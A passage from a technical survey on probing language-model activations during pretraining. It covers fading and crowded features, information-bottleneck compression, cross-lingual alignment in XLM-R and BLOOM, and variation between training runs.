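Suppose that only one direction in a layer's activations carries a yes-or-no property. The "yes" examples lie around +1 on that direction and the "no" examples around −1, each with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.5. A linear probe puts its cut-off at zero, so it makes a mistake only when the noise pushes an example more than two standard deviations the wrong way. Its accuracy is

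Φ(1 / 0.5) = Φ(2) = 97.7%

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Later in training, the model begins to represent how formal a text is, partly along the same direction. This raises the noise to 1, and accuracy falls to Φ(1 / 1) = 84.1%. The class averages are still 2 apart, so the signal is as large as before. Refitting the probe doesn't help, because zero is still the best cut-off.

A real loss of the property can produce the same accuracy. If the noise stays at 0.5 and the averages shrink to +0.5 and −0.5, accuracy is again Φ(0.5 / 0.5) = 84.1%. The two cases differ only by a factor of two in scale, so the distance between the averages distinguishes them only if the overall scale has stayed constant. Comparing texts of equal formality is a better check. If formality accounts for 0.75 of the new noise variance of 1, the noise among these texts falls back to 0.5 and accuracy returns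 to 97.7%. After a real loss, accuracy would stay at 84.1% within each group.

Accuracy drops here because there is only one direction. If formality also appeared on its own along a second direction, a linear probe could read it there and subtract it, restoring accuracy to 97.7%. Crowding therefore lowers a score when features have to share directions, or when the probe has too few labelled examples to learn the subtraction.

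Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, showed that the share of variation in a network's activations that a feature explains can keep growing long after the network has mastered the feature. They trained small networks to report two properties of a string of 32 bits. The easy property was the value of a single bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. They measured the share, called the variance explained, for each property. The networks learned the easy property almost at once, but its share kept growing, especially while they were learning the hard one. By the end they reported both perfectly, yet the easy property dominated the activations. The two directions with the most variation contained almost no information about the hard property.

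Neither property faded in these networks, so growth alone isn't enough to cause fading. But a probe that used only the directions with the most variation, or that strongly penalized large weights, could have missed the hard property altogether.

#### Checks for each cause

| Cause | Check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Probe every layer with linear and small non-linear probes, using plenty of labels | All scores fall, including those within groups of similar examples |
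| Relocation | Probe every layer with linear and small non-linear probes | The score holds up at another layer or with a non-linear probe |
| Crowding | Probe within groups of examples that share the suspected competing feature | The score recovers within groups |
| Measurement | Refit the probe on standardised activations, hash the checkpoint files and repeat on other data splits | The fall disappears |

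The measurement check should come first, since it takes little effort and the other checks are unreliable without it. Non-linear probes also need control labels. The crowding check requires a guess about which feature is competing, so a negative result may only mean that the guess was wrong.

### Suppressed features in vision models

Some of the clearest evidence of fading comes from image classifiers. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated images whose shape, texture and colour varied independently, and trained networks to classify one of the three. They fitted linear probes for all three properties to the upper layers of both the untrained and the trained networks.

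Much was already decodable before training. In an untrained AlexNet, a standard image network, a probe on the last convolutional layer identified colour perfectly. On a second set of images, in which many copies of a small letter form a large one, probes identified the large letter and the small letter each more than 60% of the time (chance was 4.3%). Training a network to classify one feature made that feature easier to decode and the others harder. For instance, a network trained on shape lost some texture and colour information, though probes still decoded both above chance.

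Features that helped predict the label sometimes became less decodable during training. When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, the networks favoured colour, and in some AlexNet layers shape became less decodable than it had been before training. The networks favoured whichever feature had been easier to decode at the start.

Hermann and Lampinen also checked for relocation in a separate experiment with small networks and strings of bits. The easy feature was a linear function of the input, while the hard one required combining bits non-linearly. The label matched the hard feature 90% of the time, and they varied how often it matched the easy one. When the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, the networks already relied on it, although it was less reliable than the hard one. Probes could decode the hard feature only when the networks were using it, and non-linear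 probes did little better. Individual input bits were still decodable with about 80% accuracy even when irrelevant to the label, so the networks kept much of the information about the bits but not the combination that made up the hard feature.

These results may not apply directly to language models. A network trained only to name shapes doesn't need texture, but a language model predicts all kinds of text, and most properties that researchers probe for help with some of it. Hermann and Lampinen also compared only the untrained network and the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, so their results don't show when the suppression happened.

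### Word identity in language models

Decoders seem to lose information about the identity of the current word over training. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B and Pythia-6.9B for each word's base form (such as "walk" for "walked") and its inflection (such as past tense or plural). Probes predicted inflection well from the earliest checkpoints, and their accuracy then improved only slightly. Accuracy on base forms was highest early in training and tended to decline afterwards.

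Selectivity, the real accuracy minus the accuracy on control labels, rose for base forms during training while accuracy fell, so control accuracy must have fallen faster. As a hypothetical example, if real accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and control accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.70, selectivity would rise from 0.02 to 0.10. Control accuracy comes from recognising the exact word, so the information that identifies the exact word faded more than the information "walk" and "walked" share.

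Layer depth probably explains more of the decline than a shift to a form that linear probes can't read. Base forms remained easy to read in the early layers and became harder to read further up, which makes sense for a decoder because its upper layers have to predict the next word and have less use for the current one. In the finished models, probes with a hidden layer were only slightly more accurate than linear ones.

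Crowding could explain the decline in the upper layers, as each word's vector takes in more of its context. It would also lower probe accuracy more for base forms than for inflection, because a probe has to separate many base forms but only a few inflections. Li and Subramani mention this difference in difficulty as an alternative to their own view that models replace information about word identity with grammatical features. Probing the same word in groups of similar contexts would help decide between the two explanations.

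#### Fading features inside Pythia

Individual features can also weaken without any probe score falling. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, low-level features faded as Pythia's grammar features became more abstract. But the study ranked features by their effect on the model's grammatical choices, and a feature can lose that influence while a probe can still decode it easily.

The measured amount of fading can depend heavily on which checkpoints the analysis includes. *Learning to Read Out* describes a method for finding directions in the readout matrix (the final weights, which turn activations into a score for each word) and tracking their strength through training. In Pythia-1B, 24% of the directions peaked early and then decayed. Excluding all checkpoints before step 256, which covers the first 0.2% of the run, reduced that share to 0.02%. The decaying directions may have been remnants of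 the random starting weights, or real features that had disappeared by step 256.

### Falling scores on RoBERTa's reasoning tests

RoBERTa's scores also fell during training on two of the reasoning tests that Liu and colleagues ran. In one, the model fills the gap in sentences such as "A chicken … has horns" with "never", "rarely", "sometimes", "often" or "always". The score was highest at step 0 and declined overall from there. In the other, the model chooses between "not" and "really" to fill the gap in sentences such as "It was … hot, it was really cold". The score rose quickly, fell for the rest of the first half of training, and rose again towards the end. Liu and colleagues concluded that the model does not store this knowledge stably.

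Both tests are behavioural, and the decline in the first may not involve any loss of knowledge. An untrained model has no basis for choosing between "never" and "always", and if it happens to assign one word a higher probability throughout, its score is the share of questions with that answer. Training then changes these probabilities, and the score can fall below its starting value. The decline in the second test is harder to explain this way, because the model improved before it got worse. Even so, it might have kept the relevant information while its predictions shifted towards the word more common in that position.

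A behavioural score can also change while the activations stay the same. At step 1,000, Pythia-1B chose the right verb form for 80.0% of a set of prompts. *Learning to Read Out* replaced the model's readout matrix with the one from the end of training, which raised the score to 92.5%. To find out whether RoBERTa lost anything, researchers would need to train a classifier on the same sentences at each checkpoint, with a step-0 baseline and control labels.

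### Trustworthiness properties in Amber

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, ran one of the largest probing studies over pretraining. They used all 360 checkpoints of the 7B model Amber and five yes-or-no properties:

| Property | What the probe has to tell apart |
|---|---|
| Reliability | true and false answers to questions that invite common misconceptions |
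| Toxicity | toxic and harmless statements about minority groups |
| Privacy | statements that do and don't violate someone's privacy |
| Fairness | stereotyped and other statements |
| Robustness | film-review sentences with and without randomly switched upper- and lower-case letters |

A linear probe was trained on the last token's activations for every layer and checkpoint, for a total of 11,520 probes per property. Accuracy rose early in pretraining and then fluctuated for the rest of the run. Probes on the middle layers were the most accurate. Probes on OLMo 7B gave similar results.

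This is a noisy plateau, not a clear case of fading. Qian and colleagues split the examples at random for each set of activations, so some of the fluctuation may come from the splits. The robustness task also has a shortcut, since randomly switched letters produce unusual tokens that a classifier could spot without a language model.

Another experiment suggests that the truthfulness direction persisted. They took the checkpoint halfway through pretraining and computed the difference between its average activations for true and false answers. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations of AmberChat, the finished chat model, raised its combined score for truthful and informative answers from 0.37 to 0.68. A vector from AmberChat itself raised it to 0.66. If the direction had disappeared or changed during the second half of pretraining, the earlier vector should have worked much less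 well.

#### Fitting and compression

Qian and colleagues also measured mutual information, how much can be learned about one quantity from another. For each layer T, they estimated mutual information with the input, I(T, X), and with the trustworthiness label, I(T, Y), using the first layer's activations in place of the input. I(T, X) rose briefly and then fell for most of pretraining, while I(T, Y) kept rising. They call the period when I(T, X) rises fitting and the period when it falls compression, in which the model discards irrelevant details and keeps what matters for the label.

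I(T, X) only fell across the released checkpoints, so they did not show the fitting phase. Qian and colleagues therefore retrained the model from scratch up to the first released checkpoint, saving extra copies along the way. In these copies, I(T, X) rose within roughly the first 0.3% of the run.

The compression phase is harder to interpret. Mutual information is difficult to compute for long vectors, so they used a substitute called HSIC (the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion). It checks whether pairs of examples that are similar in X are also similar in T, with similarity defined as

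k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²)

where σ is a fixed width. If all activations are close together compared with σ, every pair counts as nearly identical. If they are very far apart, every pair counts as unrelated. HSIC is close to zero in both cases, so steady growth in the size of the activations could make it rise and then fall with no change in information. Scale can't be the whole explanation, because it should have pulled I(T, Y) down too. But the first layer also changes during training, so the stand-in for the input is itself different at each checkpoint.

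### The dispute over compression

The idea of fitting and compression phases comes from information bottleneck theory, which holds that a good layer keeps what it needs to predict the output and discards the rest of the input. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) reported that small networks first gained information about their inputs (fitting) and then lost some of it (compression). They attributed the compression to the randomness of training on small batches and linked it to good performance on new data. If such phases were general, properties that a model doesn't need would normally fade during training.

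Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the result with the original code, then changed only the activation function, from tanh to ReLU. Tanh squeezes every unit's output into the range from −1 to 1, while ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The compression phase disappeared from the ReLU layers. The same happened in larger networks trained on handwritten digits, with a different way of estimating information.

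They traced the difference to how the information was measured. In a network without random noise, the input fully determines each layer's activations, and the mutual information between the two is generally infinite. To get a finite number, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had sorted each unit's output into 30 equal bins. Training enlarges the weights, which pushes tanh outputs towards −1 and 1. Nearly all of a single unit's outputs then land in the two outermost bins, which leaves about 1 bit of information. ReLU outputs have no upper limit, so larger weights spread them over more bins and the estimate keeps rising.

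Saxe and colleagues also disputed the other claims. Networks compressed just as much when each step used the full training set, so small batches weren't the cause. Compression was neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance on new data. The study did find a more limited kind of fading when only part of the input mattered for the task. Information about the irrelevant part fell as the network learned the task, with no separate compression phase, even though total information about the input could keep rising.

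The argument soon turned to how to estimate mutual information. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, quote a reply on the review site OpenReview saying that Saxe and colleagues "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, used estimators that adjust to the range of the activations and found compression even without saturating functions like tanh. The amount of compression varied widely with the random starting weights, and a penalty on large weights increased it. Only compression in the last layer was associated with better performance on new data. The dissertation *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defends the two phases and cites further ReLU networks that compress, one of them only with a penalty on large weights.

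Later assessments were mostly sceptical of compression. According to the summary in *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks* (2023), a 2021 review by Geiger concluded that compression is more likely to be absent, and Lorenzen and colleagues found it consistently only in the output layer. Compression seems to depend on the network, the training settings and the estimator, so it can't be assumed in a language model.

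#### Compression in language models

The newest evidence from language models is more favourable to the theory. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) used 10,000 samples of web text to measure how much OLMo 2's activations reveal about the preceding and following text. Its estimator rescales every activation vector to length 1, so growth in activation size can't create a false compression phase. It then compares each vector's direction with a set of random directions and calculates how evenly the vectors are spread over them.

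The 7B and 32B models first gained information about both the input and the output, then began to lose information about the input as the prediction error levelled off. When Conklin and colleagues looked at single tokens in the 7B model, information about the current token fell while information about the next one held steady. With three or four tokens of context, both fell. They think this is because longer stretches of preceding and following text are so alike that a model can't compress one without the other. The 1B model also gained information at first but never compressed in the same way. It oscillated for much of pretraining and drifted slowly away from the theoretical optimum.

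The loss of token information in the 7B model fits Li and Subramani's finding that base forms became harder to read in the same model. The two methods have little in common, which makes it more likely that the fading is real. But Conklin and colleagues average over all layers and look at how the activations are spread out, so a fall in their measure could come from either loss or crowding. They also point out that their estimates cover only the information in their sample of text, not everything the model represents. Researchers would still need to probe for a particular property at each layer to see whether it fades during this phase.

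## Cross-lingual alignment during multilingual pretraining

A multilingual language model learns from text in many languages. If researchers then fine-tune it on an English task, it can often do the same task in French or Hindi. The usual explanation is cross-lingual alignment, which is how similarly a model represents the same content in different languages. Researchers can probe checkpoints to see when alignment appears during pretraining and whether it rises and falls with this transfer between languages.

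### Three ways to measure alignment

#### Shared neurons

Wang and colleagues look for the neurons that carry a grammatical feature, such as number, in each language, and count how many two languages have in common. A neuron here means one position in the activation vector. To find the neurons, they train a linear probe that can work with any subset C of the positions, with the rest set to zero:

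p(label | h) = Σ p(label | h, C) · p(C), summed over all subsets C

Nobody can compute this sum, since there are more than 10^85 ways to choose 50 positions out of 1,024. The procedure therefore has three steps:

1. During training, the probe draws subsets at random, including each position with a learned probability, and maximises a lower bound on the likelihood of the labels.
2. A greedy search on validation data starts with no neurons and repeatedly adds the one that helps the probe most, until it has 50.
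3. The overlap rate for two languages is the number of neurons on both lists, divided by 50.

Some overlap occurs by chance. If a model has d positions, each neuron on the first list has a probability of 50/d of being on a random second list, so the expected overlap rate is 50/d. It falls as models get wider:

| BLOOM model | Width d | Chance overlap | Shared neurons one language pair needs to beat chance at the 5% level |
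|---|---|---|---|
| 560M | 1,024 | 4.9% | 6 |
| 1.1B | 1,536 | 3.3% | 5 |
| 1.7B | 2,048 | 2.4% | 4 |

An overlap of 10% is therefore about twice chance in the smallest model and four times chance in the largest. *Same Neurons, Different Languages* (2022), an earlier study of finished models, tested each pair of languages against chance, corrected for the number of pairs, and found that closely related languages were more likely to share neurons.

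Above-chance overlap between the neurons two languages rely on doesn't prove that the languages share a feature. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) found that in XGLM, a multilingual decoder, the neurons that matter most for subject-verb agreement overlap significantly across languages. But the overlap was no higher for the same sentence structure than for different ones. Some neurons may be important for many things, so a useful control is to compare neurons for different features across languages, such as number in Spanish and gender in French.

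#### Translation retrieval

This measure compares whole sentences. Researchers compute one vector per sentence and the cosine similarity S(i, j) between sentence i in one language and sentence j in the other. The score is the share of sentences for which

S(i, i) > S(i, j) and S(i, i) > S(j, i) for every other j

Each sentence has to be closer to its own translation than to any other candidate, in both directions. With 1,000 sentences, guessing would succeed about 0.05% of the time.

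The average similarity of translations is much less informative. In *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, a study of English and Finnish, Leino and Tiedemann (2026) found that even unrelated sentences had similar vectors, because the model packs all its vectors into a small region. Translations were more similar than unrelated sentences even in an untrained model, perhaps because names look the same in both languages.

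#### Zero-shot transfer

Researchers can also measure zero-shot transfer by training on labelled examples in only one language and testing in another. Some train only a linear probe on frozen activations, while others fine-tune the model itself. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, object that fine-tuning changes the model and that transfer scores can reflect shortcuts in the test data, such as word overlap within a test item or a bias in the answer's position. They prefer to examine the activations directly. But alignment is supposed to explain zero-shot transfer, so testing that explanation requires measuring both.

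### Early grammar and later transfer in XLM-R

In *Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models*, Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer (2022) retrained XLM-R, a 12-layer masked encoder with 270 million parameters, on web text in 100 languages. They saved 39 checkpoints over 1.5 million steps, which are available from the University of Washington's *XLMR Across Time* page. On each checkpoint they trained linear probes for parts of speech, arc prediction (whether two words are grammatically linked), arc classification (what kind of link it is), and inference between sentences.

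They recorded when each score reached 98% of its best value:

| Task | Within one language | From one language to another (average step) |
|---|---|---|
| Arc prediction | by step 20,000 in all languages | 115,000 |
| Parts of speech | usually within one checkpoint of arc prediction | 200,000 |
| Arc classification | later than both | 209,000 |
| Inference | after step 100,000 in most languages | 274,000 |

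Within a language, the model learned the tasks in the order researchers had found in English encoders, and this held for 12 of the 13 languages that all the tasks cover. Transfer between languages came later and was much less regular. Only about 21% of language pairs reached the threshold in the expected order across the four tasks, and some pairs were still improving late in the run. Transfer also depended on direction. English, for example, was easy to transfer into, and for 12 of 14 other languages, performance on English inference was at least as good as on inference in the language itself.

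The threshold makes some of these dates uncertain. The best within-language scores on inference, a task with three possible answers, were only 54% to 63%. If the best score is 58%, the threshold is 56.8%, so a fluctuation of about one point can move the date by many checkpoints. Scores for parts of speech are much higher, so the late transfer of that information is harder to explain as noise.

#### What happens in the last layer

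For many languages and tasks, the last layer's probe scores fell later in pretraining, although the model kept getting better at predicting hidden words in every language. Blevins and colleagues found that much of the information was still in the lower layers. In the languages they checked, the best layer beat the last one by an average of 7.6 points on arc classification and 2.9 on inference. The average depth of the information, weighted by probe score, moved down by up to 2.8 layers during training. Transfer scores also shifted to lower layers, by one to two layers on average, although layers 0 to 4 transferred poorly throughout.

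This information seems to have moved to lower layers rather than been lost. Blevins and colleagues suggest that the model had too little capacity for so many languages, a problem called the curse of multilinguality, but that alone doesn't explain why lower layers improved at the same time. The last layer may instead have specialised in predicting particular words. Blevins and colleagues trained only one model, so another run or a larger model might behave differently.

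### A collapse in two BLOOM models

BLOOM learned from text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. Wang and colleagues measured how much the neurons encoding number, gender and part of speech overlap across 13 languages, at checkpoints of three sizes of BLOOM. Overlap rose steadily only in the 1.7B model, though they had expected this in general. In the 560M model, overlap almost disappeared at step 600,000, the last checkpoint. In the 1.1B model, it almost disappeared at step 400,000 and later recovered.

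Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned every checkpoint on English data and tested it in other languages on natural language inference (XNLI) and part-of-speech tagging. At both collapsed checkpoints, performance was mostly random in other languages and also worse in English.

The 560M model had the highest overlap for most of its training, but its chance level is also 2.5 points higher than the 1.7B model's, so raw rates exaggerate any tendency of smaller models to share more. In the fully trained 560M model, average overlap across layers was 7% for case and 8% for mood, not far above the 4.9% expected from random lists.

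#### Possible causes

Wang and colleagues suggest that smaller models are more likely to pass through weights during training that work badly for all languages, and that larger models avoid them. They point to XLM-R's falling scores as a similar case. The comparison is weak because XLM-R's last layer declined while its lower layers improved, whereas the BLOOM models could barely do the tasks, even after fine-tuning.

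The 560M BLOOM model's apparent collapse at the end of pretraining may be due to a faulty checkpoint file. Some of the public BLOOM files are duplicates, so other errors are plausible. Riemenschneider and Frank left out two checkpoints of the 560M model because they appeared to be corrupted. The steps they report stop at 400,000, so step 600,000 is probably one of the two. Wang and colleagues also probed the finished 560M model to choose their layers, and found clear overlap for number and gender, which should not be there if the model had really collapsed at the end of pretraining.

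The greedy search might pick different neurons each time, which would make overlap noisy. But overlap fell for several features at once, and fine-tuned performance, which doesn't depend on the search, fell at the same checkpoints. So noise in the probe can't be the main cause. Variation between training runs could still explain the drops, since there is only one run of each size.

A faulty file is the best explanation for the 560M model. The 1.1B model's recovery could reflect either a temporary failure of the model or a single bad file. Comparing the checkpoint's prediction error on ordinary text with the training log would help distinguish the two. If the log shows no rise in error at step 400,000, the file is faulty.

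The steady rise in the 1.7B model is also weak evidence that size prevents collapse, because a short drop could easily have occurred between the four checkpoints.

#### Correlations with transfer

Wang and colleagues then correlated overlap with transfer scores in two ways, first using one average per checkpoint and then using a separate point for each target language at each checkpoint.

| Model | Checkpoints | XNLI, averages | XNLI, separate languages | Parts of speech, averages | Parts of speech, separate languages |
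|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 560M | 6 | 0.81 (p = 0.052) | 0.57 | 0.94 (p = 0.005) | 0.61 |
| 1.1B | 8 | 0.80 (p = 0.016) | 0.72 | 0.83 (p = 0.011) | 0.64 |
| 1.7B | 4 | 0.40 (p = 0.61) | 0.57 | 0.26 (p = 0.74) | 0.53 |

The correlations for individual languages are all statistically significant, and Wang and colleagues conclude that shared neurons and transfer are closely connected. But the seven XNLI languages at one checkpoint aren't independent observations. A bad checkpoint lowers all seven scores, so the p-values overstate the evidence.

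A single collapsed checkpoint can also produce most of a correlation. For example, five invented checkpoints with overlap rates of 20, 22, 21, 23 and 22% and transfer scores of 60, 58, 61, 59 and 60% give a correlation of −0.54. Adding one collapsed checkpoint, with an overlap of 4% and a score of 35%, raises it to 0.98. In the real data, the averages correlated strongly only in the two models that collapsed, though four checkpoints are too few to show much about the third model. Wang and colleagues would need to repeat the analysis without the collapsed checkpoints to show that ordinary changes in overlap go with changes in transfer.

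### From language-specific to shared neurons

Riemenschneider and Frank studied BLOOM-560M, BLOOM-7B1 and a small decoder that they trained on 16 languages to get more frequent checkpoints. They first trained probes to identify the language of a sentence from the activation vector of one random token. In BLOOM-560M at step 1,000, these probes worked well in every layer. By step 400,000, their accuracy had fallen to 57% in the first layer and had also dropped in the middle layers. It was still high in the last layers, which makes sense because a decoder has to produce its next word in the right language.

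Next they looked for neurons that respond to a concept, such as "earthquake" or "joy". For each of 200 concepts, they collected English sentences with and without it and machine-translated them. They scored each neuron in the feed-forward layers by how well its activation separated the two groups, and took the 500 highest-scoring neurons for each concept and language.

At first, different languages mostly used different neurons. The overlap grew sharply between steps 1,000 and 100,000 and changed little afterwards. By the end, two languages shared on average about a sixth of their top 500 neurons. This is far above the roughly 0.5% expected by chance, given that the feed-forward layers have about 200 million weights, or roughly 100,000 neurons.

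Most of the sharing developed in layers 10 to 17. The first layers had many neurons that picked out concepts, but these probably responded to particular words and were rarely shared. BLOOM-7B1 followed the same pattern. *Crosscoding Through Time* also found that BLOOM's single-language features merged into shared ones.

The translated sentences are a possible weakness, because names and numbers often stay the same in translation. A neuron that responds to a name could score well in both languages without representing the concept. But this wouldn't easily explain why sharing grew during training, or why it grew in the middle layers.

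To check that the neurons influenced the model's output, Riemenschneider and Frank set the top 500 neurons for a concept to their typical values and let the model write freely. With neurons found using Spanish sentences, the model at step 10,000 wrote mainly Spanish text about the concept. By step 400,000, it wrote about the concept mostly in English. They take this as evidence that the neurons had come to represent the concept separately from the language. English was also the most common language in the training data, so the model may have defaulted to it once the neurons stopped specifying Spanish. With neurons found using Swahili sentences, the model never wrote much Swahili.

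In Leino and Tiedemann's English–Finnish models, the number of neurons that identify the language fell quickly at first, then rose for the rest of training. This complicates the idea that a model steadily replaces language-specific neurons. These neurons were mostly in the first and last few layers, so their total can rise while the middle layers' representations are highly aligned across languages.

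### What produces alignment

#### Translated text

Developers often add translated sentence pairs to the training data to encourage alignment. Leino and Tiedemann tested this by training four decoders with 1.4 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, about 80% English and 20% Finnish. Translated pairs made up 0, 1, 2 or 5% of the text. To keep the subject matter similar, they gave all four models the same amount of text from the translation datasets and varied only how much of it they presented as pairs.

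All four models had about the same alignment at the end of training. One test was projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis, which measures how well linear combinations of the activations in one language correlate with those in the other. The score peaked at about 0.7 in the middle layers of every model, well above the score for an untrained model or for shuffled pairs.

The translated text may have helped early in training. Leino and Tiedemann steered the models from English into Finnish by adding a vector to their activations, then judged how well the Finnish text continued an English story. During the first 20,000 of about 95,000 steps, the 5% model lost the least coherence and the model without pairs lost the most. The translated pairs also reduced the number of strongly language-specific neurons by 3 to 8%, depending on the language and model. Accidental translations in the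 ordinary web text might have given all four models some of the same benefit.

#### Separately trained models

Joint training may not be necessary for languages to have similar representations. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) compared small decoders, each trained on one language. The models shared no weights or vocabulary, and a check of the nine main training corpora found at most 0.1% English in the non-English ones.

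The first comparison used linear CKA, a similarity score from 0 to 1 that ignores rotations, to measure how similar the models' activations were on translated sentences. At the last layer, the average score over 36 language pairs was 0.78 for translations and 0.17 for shuffled sentences. The score rose as the amount of training text grew from 5 MB to 1,000 MB, although the models trained on the two larger amounts were also larger.

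Zhou and colleagues then looked for a rotation that would turn one model's activations into another's:

minimise ‖XW − Y‖² over matrices W with WᵀW = I

Matching rows of X and Y hold the activations for a sentence and its translation. The condition on W allows only rotations and reflections, which leave all angles unchanged. They fitted W on about 4,000 sentence pairs per language pair and tested it on other sentence pairs. Translation retrieval rose from 0.2% without W to 88.7% with it.

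The rotation also transferred facts between models. The English model's activations for "France" were rotated and inserted into the German model while it was completing a sentence about another country's capital. Across five target languages, this made the inserted country's capital more likely in 66 to 85% of cases, compared with about half for random activations. The starting layer for the insertion was chosen for each language to give the best result, so the range is probably somewhat too high.

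These experiments show that neuron overlap can miss similar structure that lies along different directions. The same feature could be on neuron 10 in one model and spread over neurons 200 to 300 in another. Overlap would then be at chance, even though a rotation matches the two almost perfectly. Overlap therefore tests whether languages use the same neurons in a shared network.

### Does alignment explain transfer?

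Alignment, as these studies measure it, only partly explains transfer. The link is clearest for a linear probe on frozen activations, since a probe trained on English can work in French only if its direction also separates the classes there. Neuron overlap doesn't guarantee this, because it measures which neurons matter but not whether their values differ between classes in the same direction in both languages. For example, a neuron with high values for plural nouns in Spanish and low values for them in Hindi counts as shared, but a Spanish probe that relies on it will misclassify Hindi nouns.

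The best evidence on transfer during pretraining comes from an experiment on tokenizers. In *Alignment without Transfer*, Von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained 39 decoders with one billion parameters, some on one language and others on English plus German, French, Arabic or Chinese. Every tokenizer had a vocabulary of 64,000 entries, but the vocabularies were learned from 419, 20, 5 or 2 languages. A tokenizer that covers fewer languages can give each one more entries.

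These better tokenizers clearly raised translation retrieval in layers 0 to 8, while layers 9 to 15 scored high with every tokenizer. For English and German, retrieval first reached 90% at layer 10 instead of layer 13. The difference appeared within the first 2 to 5 billion tokens and lasted until training ended at 30 billion. About three quarters of the effect remained after von Rad and colleagues corrected for how well each model predicted text.

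They measured transfer as the relative drop in prediction error from adding a second language:

transfer = (error of the one-language model − error of the two-language model) / error of the one-language model

Both models had seen the same number of tokens in the target language. A positive value means that the second language helped.

| Languages the tokenizer covers | Transfer from English to the other language | Transfer to English |
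|---|---|---|
| 419 | −0.19% | −2.76% |
| 20 | −0.69% | −3.08% |
| 5 | −0.68% | −2.43% |
| 2 | −0.65% | −2.29% |

Transfer hardly changed with the tokenizer and depended far more on the languages. Adding English helped French, made little difference to German and hurt Arabic and Chinese. English improved slightly with the fairest tokenizers, but the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). One run per setting is too few to rule out small effects.

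Alignment did go with some sharing of factual knowledge. Von Rad and colleagues switched off the 100 neurons most important for a fact in one language and measured the damage to the same fact in the other language, as a ratio to the damage from switching off the neurons found in that other language. They also subtracted the damage from switching off neurons for unrelated facts. The ratio was higher with the 2-language tokenizer than with the 419-language one for French (0.56 versus 0.34) and Arabic (0.33 versus 0.10), but about the same for Chinese. So the models shared more facts between languages, but learning both languages didn't help them predict text better.

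This doesn't directly contradict Wang and colleagues, because the two studies use "transfer" to mean different things. One tests whether learning English helps a model predict French, and the other tests whether a classifier tuned on English works in French. A two-language model also has to divide its parameters between the languages, and the resulting loss in performance could hide a benefit from sharing.

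Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026), in *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tested the second kind directly. They trained XLM-R further on four language pairs, using seven combinations of three objectives: pulling translated sentences together, pulling matching words together, and predicting hidden words. They then trained on labeled English data and tested on nine other languages.

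With the whole model fine-tuned, the extra training changed average accuracy by at most 4 points in either direction on both part-of-speech tagging and sentence classification. With the model frozen and only a linear layer trained, pulling sentences together raised sentence classification accuracy by 10 to 15 points, while pulling words together without the other objectives lowered it by 6 to 20 points. The largest gains in part-of-speech tagging, 6 to 10 points, came from hidden-word prediction alone, which has no explicit alignment objective.

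Veitsman and colleagues also compared the weight changes needed for alignment with those needed for each task. The two were often unrelated or opposed for part-of-speech tagging, but agreed more often for sentence classification. Alignment therefore seems to help when it concerns the same unit of text as the task and later fine-tuning preserves it. Neither neuron overlap nor translation retrieval can show whether those conditions hold. A closer test for decoders would apply a frozen English probe to other languages at every BLOOM checkpoint and compare it with a probe refitted in each language. If the refitted probe works and the English one fails, the model represents the feature in both languages but not in the same way.

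## Variation between pretraining runs

Most probing studies follow a single pretraining run. This makes the drop in BLOOM-1.1B's neuron overlap hard to interpret, because BigScience trained that model only once. Pretraining again with a different seed can show whether a finding holds for the training recipe or only for one model. Researchers have done this mostly with small models. In those, probe scores and the order in which properties become decodable are usually similar across runs, onsets match only roughly, and the directions that probes read differ.

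### Four sources of variance

Two probing curves for the same recipe can differ for four reasons:

1. Initial weights: each pretraining seed gives the model a different random starting point.
2. Data order: the seed usually also sets the order in which the model processes its training text.
3. The probe's seed: the probe has its own random starting weights and processes its examples in a random order.
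4. The data split: a different division into training and held-out examples gives a different score.

Varying only the probe's seed and the split, which takes little compute, shifted the onset of Reblitz-Richardson's compositional moral probe by up to 3,000 steps.

Varying initial weights and data order takes a lot of compute, and most collections of pretraining runs change both at once. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) separated them for BERT fine-tuning by combining every data order with every set of starting weights for the final classification layer, and found that the two contributed about equally to the spread in performance. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that they also contributed about equally to the spread in accuracy on examples unlike the training data.

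There is less evidence on pretraining. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), benchmark accuracy varied greatly between 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, even when only the initial weights changed. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared versions of Pythia-160M meant to differ only in initial weights or only in data order, and concluded that data order may matter slightly more. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that the released versions meant to differ in initial weights have the same weights and data order. The comparison therefore can't show which factor matters more.

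Pretraining runs with identical seeds can produce different models, as Ai2's rerun of OLMo 2 1B showed. *Tracing Subliminal Learning* describes a rerun of Pythia-160M on the same version of the training software and measures how strongly one model's traits pass to another trained on its outputs. Traits passed between the rerun and the original only about as strongly as between models with the same initial weights but different data orders.

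### MultiBERTs and the bootstrap

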